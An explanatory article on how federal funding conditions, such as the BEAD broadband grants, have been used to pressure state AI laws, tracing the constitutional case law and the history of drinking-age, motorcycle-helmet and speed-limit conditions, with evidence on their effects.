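# Conditions on federal funding as a way to shape state AI regulation

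## How federal money can change state law

A funding condition is a term that a recipient must meet to receive or keep federal money. Some conditions only govern how a state spends its grant. Others give the state a financial reason to pass, change or stop enforcing a law, even where Congress has no power to order it to do so. Since 2025, federal officials have tried to use such conditions against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A Senate provision would have made broadband grants depend on a pause in enforcing those laws, but the Senate struck it on July 1, 2025 (Hung, 2026). That December, President Trump tried again with an executive order, which according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Both attempts relied on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion grant program that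 Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet service.

States find federal money hard to refuse because they receive so much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grants to State and Local Governments* (2025) puts federal grants to states and localities at about $1.1 trillion in fiscal year 2024. Federal funds made up 36.1% of state government revenue in fiscal 2022, up from 22.0% in 1993, though pandemic aid accounts for part of the rise. The share ranged from 22.2% in North Dakota to 50.5% in Louisiana. Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, accounted for 56.8% of all grant spending in fiscal 2023. Highway aid came next at $47.7 billion, less than a twelfth of the Medicaid figure. A threat to a state's Medicaid money is therefore much larger than a threat to part of its highway money.

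### Where the spending power comes from

Article I of the Constitution lists the powers of Congress, beginning with the power to tax and to spend for the "common Defence and general Welfare of the United States." James Madison thought "general Welfare" referred only to the other powers on the list, so Congress could spend money to regulate interstate commerce or run post offices but not on subjects outside the list. Alexander Hamilton read the phrase as granting a separate power to spend. The Supreme Court sided with Hamilton in *United States v. Butler* (1936), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), so Congress may spend on subjects it has no power to regulate.

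The government still lost *Butler*. Congress had taxed processors of farm products and used the proceeds to pay farmers who agreed to plant less. Six of the nine justices saw this as regulating farm production, which they believed the Constitution left to the states.

A year later the Court upheld a much larger scheme. The Social Security Act of 1935 taxed employers of eight or more people at 1% of wages in 1936, rising to 3%. Employers could subtract what they paid into a state unemployment fund, up to 90% of the federal tax, if a federal board had certified that the state's law met minimum standards. If a state passed no such law, its employers owed the full tax, and the money went into the general Treasury. An Alabama company sued to get back the $46.14 it had paid, arguing among other things that Congress was forcing the states to legislate.

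In *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo (1937) answered that the argument that the federal tax credit drove states to pass unemployment laws under "the whip of economic pressure" "confuses motive with coercion." Alabama could repeal its law overnight and would lose only the credit. He also suggested that many states had wanted such laws but held back for fear that a levy on their own industries would drive business to neighboring states. Only Wisconsin had acted before 1935, but by Cardozo's count another 42 of the 48 states had followed by May 1937. Such rapid adoption is consistent with both his explanation and his opponents'.

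Cardozo left two matters open. He declined to say where pressure becomes compulsion, calling it a question of degree, and he declined to approve a tax credit that depended on a state law unrelated to any national concern. The Court returned to both in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), where it upheld the drinking-age condition, and to the first in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the only case in which it has struck down a condition as coercive. From these and other decisions the Congressional Research Service draws four main limits:

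- **Clear notice:** a state must be able to tell what it agrees to by taking the money.
- **Relatedness:** the condition must bear on the federal interest in the program that supplies the money.
- **Coercion:** the financial pressure must leave the state a real choice.
- **Independent constitutional bar:** Congress may not pay a state to violate some other part of the Constitution, for example by punishing prisoners cruelly.

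The words "general Welfare" themselves hardly limit anything, since the courts defer to Congress on what serves it.

### Preemption, commandeering and conditions

Congress can override state law more directly through preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, whether or not the state takes federal money. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, as it did for airlines' rates, routes and services in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. But preemption requires Congress to act under one of its listed powers, usually the power over interstate commerce, and to agree on a text that displaces state law.

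Congress sometimes preempts state law only in part. It sets federal standards and lets a state run the program if the state adopts standards at least as strict. If a state declines, the federal government runs the program and pays for it. Much federal law on workplace safety and pollution follows this pattern.

Congress may not order a state to legislate or to administer a federal program. Lawyers call such an order commandeering. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992), is also the clearest illustration of how Congress can use a condition to seek what it may not order, because the statute at issue contained both a condition and a command.

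The statute, from 1985, dealt with low-level radioactive waste, such as used medical fluids and protective clothing from nuclear plants. Only three states had disposal sites, and Congress wanted the others to provide for their own waste, so it offered them money. The money came from a surcharge that states with sites could add to the price of taking waste from elsewhere. The Secretary of Energy collected part of the surcharge, held it in escrow and paid shares to states that reached set milestones in developing sites. Congress also let states with sites charge more for waste from states that missed the deadlines, and eventually refuse it. If a state had still not provided for its waste by a certain date, it had to take ownership of the waste when the producer asked, and was liable for the producer's losses if it did not do so promptly.

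Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, upheld the payments and the access rules but struck down the duty to take ownership. A state that missed a milestone lost its share of the escrow money but could otherwise carry on as before or do nothing. Under the ownership rule, it had to either take the waste or regulate as Congress instructed, and Congress had no power to impose either one. Nobody doubted that Congress could have regulated waste disposal itself and preempted every state law on the subject, but the ownership rule was unconstitutional because it ordered the states to act.

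O'Connor defended the distinction on grounds of political accountability. Voters know to blame Congress for an unpopular rule when it regulates people directly, but when it makes a state do the regulating, state officials take the blame and the members of Congress who designed the rule escape it. With a grant, she reasoned, a state's residents can still decide to decline the money. This argument is less convincing for large grants than it was for the small sums in the waste escrow account. Residents pay federal taxes whether or not their state accepts a grant, and a legislature that passes an unpopular law to protect a third of the state's revenue will also take much of the blame. The limit on coercion is meant to address this problem, but it applies only in extreme cases.

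The Court extended the ban to executive officials in *Printz v. United States* (1997), when it freed local law enforcement officers from a federal duty to run background checks on gun buyers. In the encyclopedia entry *New York v. United States*, Caminker reads that case and *Printz* together as protecting both those who make state law and those who carry it out. It remained unclear whether Congress could forbid a state to legislate, as opposed to ordering it to. A 1992 federal statute had prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey, which wanted to permit it, repealed some of its own bans. The Court ruled for New Jersey in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), calling it a "matter of happenstance" that the earlier cases had concerned orders to act, as quoted in Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.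 The government could not defend the betting statute as preemption either, because preemption regulates private actors and this provision regulated only states.

*Murphy* matters for AI because House members first wrote the 2025 ban as a flat prohibition, with no funding condition. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* describes a ten-year bar on states and localities enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Some commentators called this an unconstitutional command to the states. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation rejects that objection, and on the main point it is probably right. In *Murphy*, Justice Samuel Alito noted that the airline statute also speaks of what states may not do, but that its effect is to give airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. A court could likewise read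 a ban on enforcing AI laws as giving AI companies a right. That reading works less well for state laws that govern only how a state's own agencies use AI, because blocking those laws gives no private company a right.

A funding condition avoids this dispute because the state can refuse it. New York's officials had supported the waste statute, but O'Connor held that their support could not make a federal command constitutional. A condition, by contrast, binds a state only because the state has accepted it. The Court applied this requirement of acceptance strictly in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), where a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials under a religious-liberty statute that applies to federally funded prisons. The Court refused because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the officials' employer had agreed to the terms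 and they had not.

### Four ways in which conditions differ

Congress can offer new money for compliance, as it did with the waste escrow account, or take away money that a state would otherwise have received, as it did with highway funds in states that kept a drinking age below 21. Whether a condition is a bonus or a penalty depends on what money the state was already counting on, which is often arguable. The unemployment tax credit, for example, could be described as a reward for states that acted or as a fine on employers in states that did not. Courts care about the difference because a threat to existing money looks more like coercion than the offer of a new grant does.

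Some funding conditions govern the activity the money pays for, as when Congress funds internet access for libraries and requires them to install filtering software. A crossover condition puts money for one purpose at risk over a state's policy on another. Stephanie Becker, summarizing a study by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, gives the example of a 1974 statute, passed to save fuel after the oil embargo, in which Congress cut off approval of highway projects in any state with a speed limit above 55 miles per hour. She distinguishes crossover conditions from "crosscutting" requirements, which apply to nearly all grants at once, like the ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Crossover conditions are open to the objection that the demand has too little to do with the money. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition on that ground,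 but lower courts have, mostly when an agency had imposed the condition.

**Formula or discretionary grant.** In a formula grant, a statute sets each state's share using figures such as population or poverty rates. In a discretionary grant, an agency chooses the recipients, usually through a competition. An official who wants to withhold a formula share must find authority to do so, and everyone can see what the state has lost. An agency choosing among applicants can award points to states whose laws it likes, and a losing state may find it hard to prove that its laws were the reason.

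The Constitution gives the power of the purse to Congress alone, so an agency can add a funding condition only if Congress has delegated the authority to do so. An executive order cannot supply that authority. A state that objects to an agency's condition can therefore argue that the agency exceeded its statute, in addition to invoking the four constitutional limits. Agency conditions are also easier to undo, since the next administration can often drop them without a vote in Congress. The Senate's AI plan would have put the condition into a statute, while the executive order on AI depends on what existing law lets an agency do with BEAD money.

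### The AI laws at stake, and three ways a condition can end

State AI laws differ a good deal. Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025), in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*, mention bans on algorithmic bias, labels for AI-generated content and restrictions on automated decision-making, which is the use of software to decide or help decide matters such as hiring or credit. Labeling laws require fairly little of a company, while rules on automated decisions can require it to test a system or let people contest the result. Some states have also passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious incidents. Deepfake laws, which cover fabricated images, video or audio of real people, mostly concern sexual imagery and elections. A funding condition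 against "AI regulation" could cover all of these laws or only a few, depending on its wording.

Whether a condition works is a separate question from whether it is lawful. For whoever sets the condition, the best result is a rule that the state keeps and enforces for years. The strongest evidence of such a result is that the state keeps the rule after the federal money stops. The state unemployment laws of the 1930s have lasted, but so has the federal tax credit that encouraged them, so their survival does not show what the states would have done without it.

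Nominal compliance means that a state meets the terms on paper while little changes in practice. Cardozo recognized this risk in 1937, when he wrote that an unemployment law that denied reasonable protection to the unemployed would be "one in name and nothing more." He therefore accepted the minimum standards that Congress had attached to the credit. If a condition requires a state to stop enforcing a law, the state could comply nominally by promising not to enforce the law without repealing it. Companies might keep obeying it in case enforcement resumes.

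A regulatory vacuum arises when states remove or suspend their rules and no federal rule replaces them. Congress has sometimes wanted something close to this, as when it deregulated the airlines. It cut federal controls on fares and routes and barred states from imposing their own, because it expected competition to serve passengers better. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the proposed AI ban was far broader, closer to a ban on any state law regulating airplanes. Under the conditions on drinking ages or unemployment insurance, states had to adopt a rule to qualify, so a state that refused kept the law it had. Under the AI conditions, states have to give up rules, and if every state agreed, there would be a vacuum wherever Congress had not passed rules of its own.

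## The drinking age and South Dakota v. Dole

The National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984 is probably the best-known crossover condition in American law. Under it, a state that lets people under 21 buy alcohol loses part of its federal highway money. All 50 states had a drinking age of 21 within about four years, and all still do. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), and courts still judge funding conditions by the test from that case.

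States had chosen their own drinking ages since Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, ended in 1933. Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, count 32 states with a drinking age of 21 that year and 16 with one between 18 and 20. Thirty states lowered theirs between 1970 and 1976, around the time 18-year-olds gained the right to vote. Researchers soon reported more crashes among young drivers, and states began raising the age again. Grant (2011), in *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age*, counts thirteen that did so between 1976 and 1980, usually by a year, and twelve more between 1981 and 1983. Neighboring states often had different drinking ages, so teenagers drove across what campaigners called "blood borders" to drink and then drove home.

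Congress first tried persuasion, declaring in a January 1983 law that it "strongly encourages" every state to prohibit alcohol sales to people under 21, with no penalty for states that ignored it. Transportation bills also offered states money for measures against drunk driving, including higher drinking ages. In a Gallup poll that year, more than three-quarters of Americans already favored a national drinking age of 21. Grant names President Reagan as the main objector, but Reagan changed his mind in June 1984 and signed the Act on July 17.

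### The penalty and the timetable

Highway aid is a formula grant, and the Act required the Secretary of Transportation to withhold part of it from states that did not comply. According to the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* (2024), which includes the history of amendments, a state that had not complied by October 1, 1986 would lose 5% of its share of certain highway funds for that fiscal year and 10% for the next. The condition covers the purchase and public possession of alcohol but not drinking itself, so a state can comply and still let a 19-year-old have a beer at home.

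As first written, the penalty lasted only those two years, and a state that raised its drinking age later would get the withheld money back. Texas and Kansas passed laws under which the age could drop back once the federal penalty expired, according to Miron and Tetelbaum, and seven states, including Texas, provided for repeal if the courts struck down the Act. In April 1986 Congress removed the expiration by extending the penalty to every later year. Under the present text, states cannot recover money withheld after September 30, 1988. The rate has been 8% since fiscal 2012, when Congress also reorganized the highway programs to which it applies, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean a smaller loss.

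About 20 states had a drinking age of 21 when Reagan signed the Act, judging by the effective dates that Miron and Tetelbaum list. *Preventing Impaired Driving* puts the number at 25, perhaps because it counts laws that had passed but not yet taken effect. Another 23 states followed by the end of October 1986, eight of them in the last two months. Seven missed the first deadline. Colorado, Idaho, Louisiana, Montana and Ohio changed their laws between March and August 1987, shortly before the penalty doubled. South Dakota changed its law in April 1988, after it had lost in the Supreme Court, and Wyoming was last, in July.

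The bunching around the deadlines is good evidence that the money affected when states acted, but weaker evidence that it decided whether they acted, because so many had been moving toward 21 on their own. The most reluctant states fairly clearly acted because of the federal penalty, since their legislatures passed laws with clauses that would repeal them if the penalty ended.

### South Dakota's argument and the Court's test

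South Dakota allowed 19-year-olds to buy beer with up to 3.2% alcohol, as the National Constitution Center notes. It sued Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, relying mainly on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition. Section 2 of the amendment bans bringing alcohol into a state in violation of that state's laws. South Dakota read this as leaving the drinking age to the states alone. It argued that if Congress could not set the age by law, it could not use highway money to get the same result.

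The state lost in the lower courts, and on June 23, 1987, the Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist did not decide whether Congress could set a national drinking age directly. He wrote that even if it could not, it could encourage the states to adopt that age, provided that the offer served the general welfare and respected the four limits on funding conditions.

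Rehnquist deferred to Congress on whether the condition served the general welfare. Congress had concluded that different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drink and drive. No state could solve that problem alone while a neighboring state allowed beer sales to 18-year-olds.

The drinking-age condition easily met the requirement of clear notice. A legislator could read in a few lines what the state had to do, by when, and what percentage of funds it would otherwise lose.

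Rehnquist found the drinking age directly related to the highway program because safe interstate travel is one of the main purposes of highway spending, and drunk teenage drivers make that travel less safe. He based this on the program's purpose and did not ask whether the condition governed how a state spent its highway money.

**Independent constitutional bar.** Much of South Dakota's case depended on this limit, which the state took to mean that Congress may not use money to reach a subject the Constitution places beyond its power. Rehnquist read it as forbidding only conditions that would induce states to violate the Constitution themselves. Raising the drinking age to 21 violates nobody's rights, so the Twenty-first Amendment was no obstacle. Under South Dakota's reading, Congress could have attached few conditions on subjects outside its listed powers, which would have moved the law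 a long way back toward Madison's view of the spending power.

**Coercion.** Rehnquist accepted that an offer could be so large "as to pass the point at which pressure turns into compulsion," a phrase he took from Cardozo's 1937 opinion. South Dakota argued that the number of states that had complied was a sign that they had no choice. Rehnquist answered that a condition does not become unconstitutional because it succeeds. The state stood to lose 5% of the money from certain highway programs, a penalty he called "relatively mild encouragement."

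The loss was even smaller as a share of the state's whole budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 coercion case, Chief Justice John Roberts put the money at stake in *Dole* at less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget. If his figure reflects the 5% rate, the 10% rate would have cost the state less than 1% of its budget. South Dakota could have covered such a loss with a small tax increase or by delaying some road repairs.

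Such a small penalty probably worked because state governments lost little by raising the drinking age, apart from some alcohol tax revenue. Most voters approved, and the people most directly affected were aged 18 to 20 and would soon be 21. Legislatures had to weigh complaints from that group, and from bars and brewers, against an annual loss of highway funds that opponents could describe in miles of unpaved road. The same percentage might well have failed to change a policy that a state's voters or largest industries cared about more.

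### O'Connor's dissent

Two justices dissented, for different reasons. William Brennan agreed with South Dakota that the Twenty-first Amendment reserves the power to set the drinking age to the states, and thought Congress could not use a grant to take that power away. Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the opinion in *New York v. United States* five years later, objected to the weak connection between drinking ages and highway construction. In *Dissenting Opinion (O'Connor)* (1987), she called the Act "an attempt to regulate the sale of liquor." She accepted the Court's list of limits but disagreed with how it applied the relatedness limit.

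Justice O'Connor's test, in dissent, was whether a condition specifies how the state is to spend the money. In her view, Congress may require that a highway it pays for be safe, but it may not require the state to change its laws on other subjects because they have some distant effect on road safety. Otherwise Congress could regulate almost anything, since nearly every part of social and economic life makes some use of the roads. She gave the example of Congress conditioning highway money on a state moving its capital, on the theory that government offices should be close to an interstate.

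She also argued that the Act fitted its purpose badly because it stopped young people from buying alcohol even when they had no plans to drive, and did nothing about older drunk drivers, who were far more numerous. The Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* quotes her as writing that teenagers "pose only a small part of the drunken driving problem." Later figures support her point about numbers but also show why Congress singled out the young. *An Examination of the Criticisms of the Minimum Legal Drinking Age 21* (Fell, 2008), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that drivers aged 15 to 20 made up 11% of the drinking drivers in fatal crashes in 2006 but held only about 6% of driver's licenses.

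O'Connor's test is easier to apply than Rehnquist's majority test, because a judge can usually tell whether a condition governs how the grant is used. It would also have ended most crossover conditions. Rehnquist's test can allow them, but the result depends heavily on how broadly a court describes a program's purpose. A drinking age is related to highway money if the money is for "safe interstate travel," but the connection is much harder to see if the money is for building roads.

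Although seven justices joined the majority, *Dole* left open how closely a condition must relate to the purpose of the money, which matters for any attempt to tie broadband money to AI laws. South Dakota admitted that, apart from the Twenty-first Amendment, it had never called the condition unrelated to a national concern. Groups supporting the state asked the Court to require a direct relation between a condition and the purpose of the money. In a footnote, Rehnquist declined to decide whether the Constitution requires one, because South Dakota had not asked for that rule and the drinking-age condition would satisfy it anyway. In *New York* in 1992, O'Connor treated *Dole* as settled law but added that a condition must bear some relationship to the purpose of the spending, or else the spending power would leave the other limits on Congress with no practical effect.

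### Did the higher age save lives?

The safety case for the Act depends on whether a drinking age of 21 prevents deaths, and on whether federal pressure prevented deaths by spreading that limit to reluctant states. The evidence on the first question is much stronger.

In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2007) used a method called regression discontinuity. People just under 21 are almost identical to people just over 21, except that the older group can legally buy alcohol. Death rates change gradually with age for many reasons, but those reasons should not cause a sudden jump at 21. Carpenter and Dobkin therefore fitted one trend to death rates below 21 and another to death rates above it, and measured the gap between the two trends at 21.

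Carpenter and Dobkin found that people drink on 21% more days once they turn 21, and that their overall death rate rises by 9%. Deaths in motor vehicle crashes rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%. Their 2011 article, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, adds a comparison of states before and after they changed the drinking age. Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011) summarizes the combined result as about 8 additional deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 21 if the drinking age were lowered to 18.

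The design is weak for this purpose because it measures what happens at 21, when people gain legal access to alcohol after years without it, and an 18-year-old might react differently. Miron and Tetelbaum add that a similar jump might appear at whatever age the law first allows drinking, in which case a lower limit would partly move the deaths to younger people. Grant calls the result sound but "local," meaning that it holds for people close to 21 but may not hold for everyone the law affects. DeSimone, in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, repeated the analysis on later data and again found an increase in deaths involving alcohol. His estimate for crashes was not statistically significant over the whole period, although it was highly significant after 2010. The jump in suicides had shrunk considerably.

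Miron and Tetelbaum studied the second issue, which matters more for judging funding conditions. Using data from every state from 1976 to 2005, they tested whether the traffic death rate among 18- to 20-year-olds fell when a state raised its drinking age to 21. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and a separate trend in each state. They also controlled for unemployment, income, beer taxes, miles driven, seat belt laws and limits on drivers' blood alcohol. They then repeated the estimate without the states that had acted early.

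| States included | Estimated change in traffic deaths at ages 18 to 20 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 8% lower | Yes |
| Only states that moved to 21 in 1983 or later | 7% lower | Yes |
| Only states that moved in 1984 or later | 6% lower | No |
| Only states that moved in 1985 or later | 1% lower | No |
| All states except Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey | 3.5% lower | No |

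The benefit almost disappears in states that raised their drinking age after the Act passed. In states that raised it before 1984, deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change, but within two years the difference was no longer significant. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the early states may have acted because their residents were already worried about drunk driving. Those states may also have enforced the new age more seriously or adopted other safety measures at the same time. A state that raised its age only to keep its highway money had less reason to take these steps, so its law would be a case of nominal compliance.

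When Reagan signed the Act, he justified it by citing falls in teenage driving deaths of 26% in New Jersey, 23% in Illinois and 31% in Michigan. All three are among the four states without which Miron and Tetelbaum's estimate is no longer statistically significant. Congress was using the experience of the most willing states to predict what would happen in reluctant ones. Grant found the same pattern in the wider research. Early studies that compared many states over time put the reduction in deaths at about 13%, and later ones at 6% or 7% on average. His work had funding from Choose Responsibility, a group that wants 18- to 20-year-olds to be able to drink legally, but the pattern he describes rests on other researchers' published estimates.

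Still, Miron and Tetelbaum's estimate for the late states is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the national average. The estimated 1% reduction has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is consistent with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 6%. Their year-by-year results also show that in the states that raised their drinking age after 1984, traffic deaths were about 10% higher one to two years after the change. A higher drinking age is unlikely to have caused so large an increase. Deaths in those states seem to have been rising already, so the model may be picking up some other cause.

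Supporters of the law also point to evidence about alcohol. If better cars or wider use of seat belts explained the fall in deaths, drunk and sober crashes should have declined together, and at every age. Fell reports that drivers' alcohol involvement in fatal crashes dropped significantly more among 18- to 20-year-olds than among people 21 and over when the new limits came in. McCartt, Hellinga and Kirley (2010), in *The effects of minimum legal drinking age 21 laws on alcohol-related driving*, found that the share of fatally injured drivers aged 16 to 20 with alcohol in their blood fell from 61% in 1982 to 31% in 1995, a steeper decline than in older groups. But the share also fell among 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the change did not directly affect. They may have had fewer friends old enough to buy alcohol for them, or the campaigns of those years against drunk driving may have reached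 them too.

Carpenter and Dobkin's work also suggests that the limit made a difference in the states that Congress had pressured. Their data include those states, because every state had a drinking age of 21 by the years they studied. If the limit made no difference there, the jump in the remaining states would have to be much larger than the national figure of 14%. That is possible but seems less likely than a moderate effect in both groups.

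Literature reviews support the law. *Examining the Intended and Unintended Impacts of Raising a Minimum Legal Drinking* found 48 studies of harms such as drunk driving and crashes, of which 35 linked a higher age to a significant or relevant decrease. Boston University describes "Case Closed," a review led by the public health researcher William DeJong, as strong evidence that the law saves lives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that the age limit saves about 900 lives a year, which is probably too high if the later studies are right. The federal condition must account for only some of the lives saved, because some states would have had a drinking age of 21 without it.

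### Why no state has gone back

The most serious challenge to the law came in the 2000s. In 2006 the group Choose Responsibility called for repealing the Act so that states could return to a drinking age of 18. Starting in 2008, more than 100 college presidents and other higher education officials signed the Amethyst Initiative, a call to reconsider the age of 21. They argued that the ban pushed students into secret and more dangerous drinking. According to Filter, an online magazine about drug policy, the campaign won some support and then slowly faded, hurt in part by a public feud with mothers whose children had died. Its main lasting effect may have been the new research it prompted, most of which supported the existing age. Several state legislatures have considered bills to lower the age, without success.

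The penalty is part of the reason states keep the drinking age at 21. A state that lowered its age today would lose 8% of the affected highway money every year and could never recover it. The first state to do so would also be acting alone. Miron and Tetelbaum cite work by Lovenheim and Slemrod showing that traffic deaths rise where people can reach a place with a lower drinking age nearby, so that state's change would bring back deaths among young people who drive across state lines to drink. A vote for repeal would also be hard to defend, given the studies of deaths at age 21 and the public's steady support for the limit.

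These reasons all favor keeping the law, so we can't tell from its survival which of them is keeping it in place. Texas and Kansas wrote their expiry clauses in the mid-1980s because they expected to want a lower age once the money was safe. But after decades with an age of 21, their voters might well keep it even if Congress dropped the penalty.

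## Speed limits, motorcycle helmets and drunk-driving limits

States adopted motorcycle helmet laws and the speed limit of 55 miles per hour to protect their highway money. Congress stopped penalizing states without helmet laws in 1976 and repealed the national speed limit in 1995, so these two rules give better evidence than the drinking age of what states do when a penalty ends. To lower the limit on alcohol in drivers' blood, Congress offered states a bonus in 1998 and added a penalty in 2000, which allows a comparison of the two methods.

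### Motorcycle helmets

No state required motorcycle helmets before 1966. The Highway Safety Act of that year provided for national standards that state safety programs had to meet. In 1967, the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard requiring states to make every motorcycle rider wear a helmet. A state without an approved program could lose its highway safety grants and 10% of its federal highway construction money, according to *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives and Reduce Costs to Society* (1991) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

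*Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that 22 states had universal helmet laws, which cover riders of all ages, by the end of 1967. The number rose to 36 a year later and 47 by 1975. Some states complied reluctantly. Michigan passed a law in 1967, repealed it in 1968 and passed it again in 1969. Kansas and Oklahoma exempted adults for a few years before restoring full coverage.

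By 1975 only California, Illinois and Utah had no universal helmet law, and the Secretary of Transportation prepared to withhold money from them. Congress responded in 1976 by removing the 10% penalty and forbidding the Secretary to require helmet laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* cites the approaching penalty as part of the reason. The threat had worked on 47 states, but Congress would not let the Secretary penalize the last three, which included California, the state with the most House seats.

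By 1980, 27 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to young riders, usually those under 18. Motorcycle deaths rose 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979, according to TR News. The repeals can't explain the whole increase, because people were also riding more. Federal figures reproduced by Preusser and colleagues show that motorcycle travel grew 44% over the same three years, and that the death rate per mile among operators was the same in 1979 as in 1976. However, official estimates of motorcycle mileage are unreliable, and deaths per registered motorcycle rose by about a third.

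Comparisons of death rates with and without a universal law are more informative. GAO reviewed 20 such studies, most of which found rates 20% to 40% lower while a universal law was in force. Several also covered the period after repeal, and found that the rate rose by about as much as it had fallen after adoption. Between 92% and 100% of riders wore helmets under universal laws, compared with generally 42% to 59% where the law covered only young riders or there was no law. Young riders often went without helmets even under laws that covered them, probably because police can't easily judge a passing rider's age.

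Congress tried again in 1991, with a bonus and a much weaker penalty. States with both a universal helmet law and a seat belt law could receive special grants for up to three years. Under Title 23 of the U.S. Code, if a state lacked either law, the Secretary would move 1.5% of certain highway funds into the state's safety program for fiscal 1995 and 3% in later years. The state still received the money but could not build roads with it.

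Twenty-five states without universal helmet laws let the transfer happen. The Congressional Research Service calls the federal incentives effective, which is true of the 1966 penalty. But Preusser and colleagues conclude that the 1991 measures had "little effect," and GAO's count supports them. Twenty-four states had universal laws in May 1991, before Congress acted, and only Maryland joined them afterwards. Congress repealed the helmet part of the transfer in November 1995.

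Arkansas and Texas then repealed their universal helmet laws in 1997, keeping the requirement for riders under 21 and, in Texas, for some older riders. Preusser and colleagues compared 1996, the last full year under the old laws, with 1998, the first full year without them. Before the change, roadside observers in both states saw 97% of riders wearing helmets. By May 1998 the share had fallen to 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas.

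Deaths among motorcycle operators rose by 21% in Arkansas and 31% in Texas, compared with 7% nationally. The Arkansas figure is weak evidence, since deaths rose only from 19 to 23 while motorcycle registrations grew by 28%. In Texas, deaths rose from 101 to 132 while registrations hardly changed. Ambulance records are better evidence for Arkansas, where the share of injured operators with head injuries rose from about 20% to 28%.

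Today 17 states and the District of Columbia require all riders to wear helmets, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026). Another 30 states cover only some riders, and Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire have no requirement. Twelve of the 17 have kept their laws since the original penalty was in force, judging by Preusser and colleagues' history and the state list in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Motorcycle helmet use laws* (2026). The other five, California, Louisiana, Maryland, Oregon and Washington, adopted or restored theirs later. The penalty may therefore have had a lasting effect in about a quarter of the states, although some of the 12 would probably have required helmets anyway.

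Public support did not stop states from repealing universal helmet laws. In an NHTSA survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, 81% of motor vehicle occupants favored these laws, as did 75% of those in states whose laws covered only some riders. Most of these supporters never ride a motorcycle, so they had much less reason to lobby a legislature than the opponents, who belonged to riders' groups that regarded the laws as an attack on personal freedom.

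Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that 22,058 more riders would have survived if every state had required all riders to wear helmets from 1976 to 2022, as Safety+Health's *'A commonsense rule'* reports. This is not an estimate of deaths caused by Congress's decision in 1976, since three states had refused to comply even under the penalty.

A Senate bill and a House bill would repeal the District of Columbia's motorcycle helmet requirement, according to *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC* (Austin, 2026). Congress can legislate directly for the District, so it needs no funding condition to change the rule there.

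### The 55-mile-per-hour limit

Under the national speed limit of January 1974, a state that refused to comply could get no federally aided highway project approved, a far more severe penalty than the helmet rule's. Every state complied. Nevada was the last, in 1975, according to Time.

A state could post a 55 mph limit without enforcing it, so Congress also required states to submit data on how fast people drove. If more than half the vehicles on a state's roads exceeded 55, the Secretary had to cut its highway aid by up to 10%, according to *National Maximum Speed Limit* (Roberts 1983), a memo the future Chief Justice wrote as a White House lawyer.

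This test gave states a reason to keep the share of speeders just below half, but little reason to reduce it further. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bucking the 55 m.p.h. speed limit* reports that road checks in Nevada in 1985 found 49.9% of motorists driving faster than 55. Several states also set their speeding fines as low as $5, according to Governing, and in 1975 the Nevada Legislature considered a bill to limit the penalty for breaking the federal limit and keep violations out of the license points system. Congress's own measurements documented this widespread nominal compliance.

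In May 1986 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole told the governors of Arizona and Vermont that she planned to withhold up to 10% of their federal aid for building non-interstate roads, because more than half of their drivers were speeding. The Los Angeles Times' *10 States Face Loss of Highway Funds for Ignoring Speed Limit* (1986) listed eight more states at risk, including California. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on some rural roads. As in 1976, Congress relaxed a rule soon after the executive branch had prepared to penalize states under it.

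### Nevada v. Skinner

Nevada had meanwhile arranged a test case. In June 1985 its legislature allowed the state transportation department to post a 70 mph limit, which would lapse as soon as federal officials threatened the state's highway aid. At 7:30 a.m. on July 1, 1986, the department posted the new limit on a 33-mile stretch of Interstate 80. About a minute later, the head of the Federal Highway Administration's Nevada office gave notice that he would withhold all future highway funds, and the limit expired.

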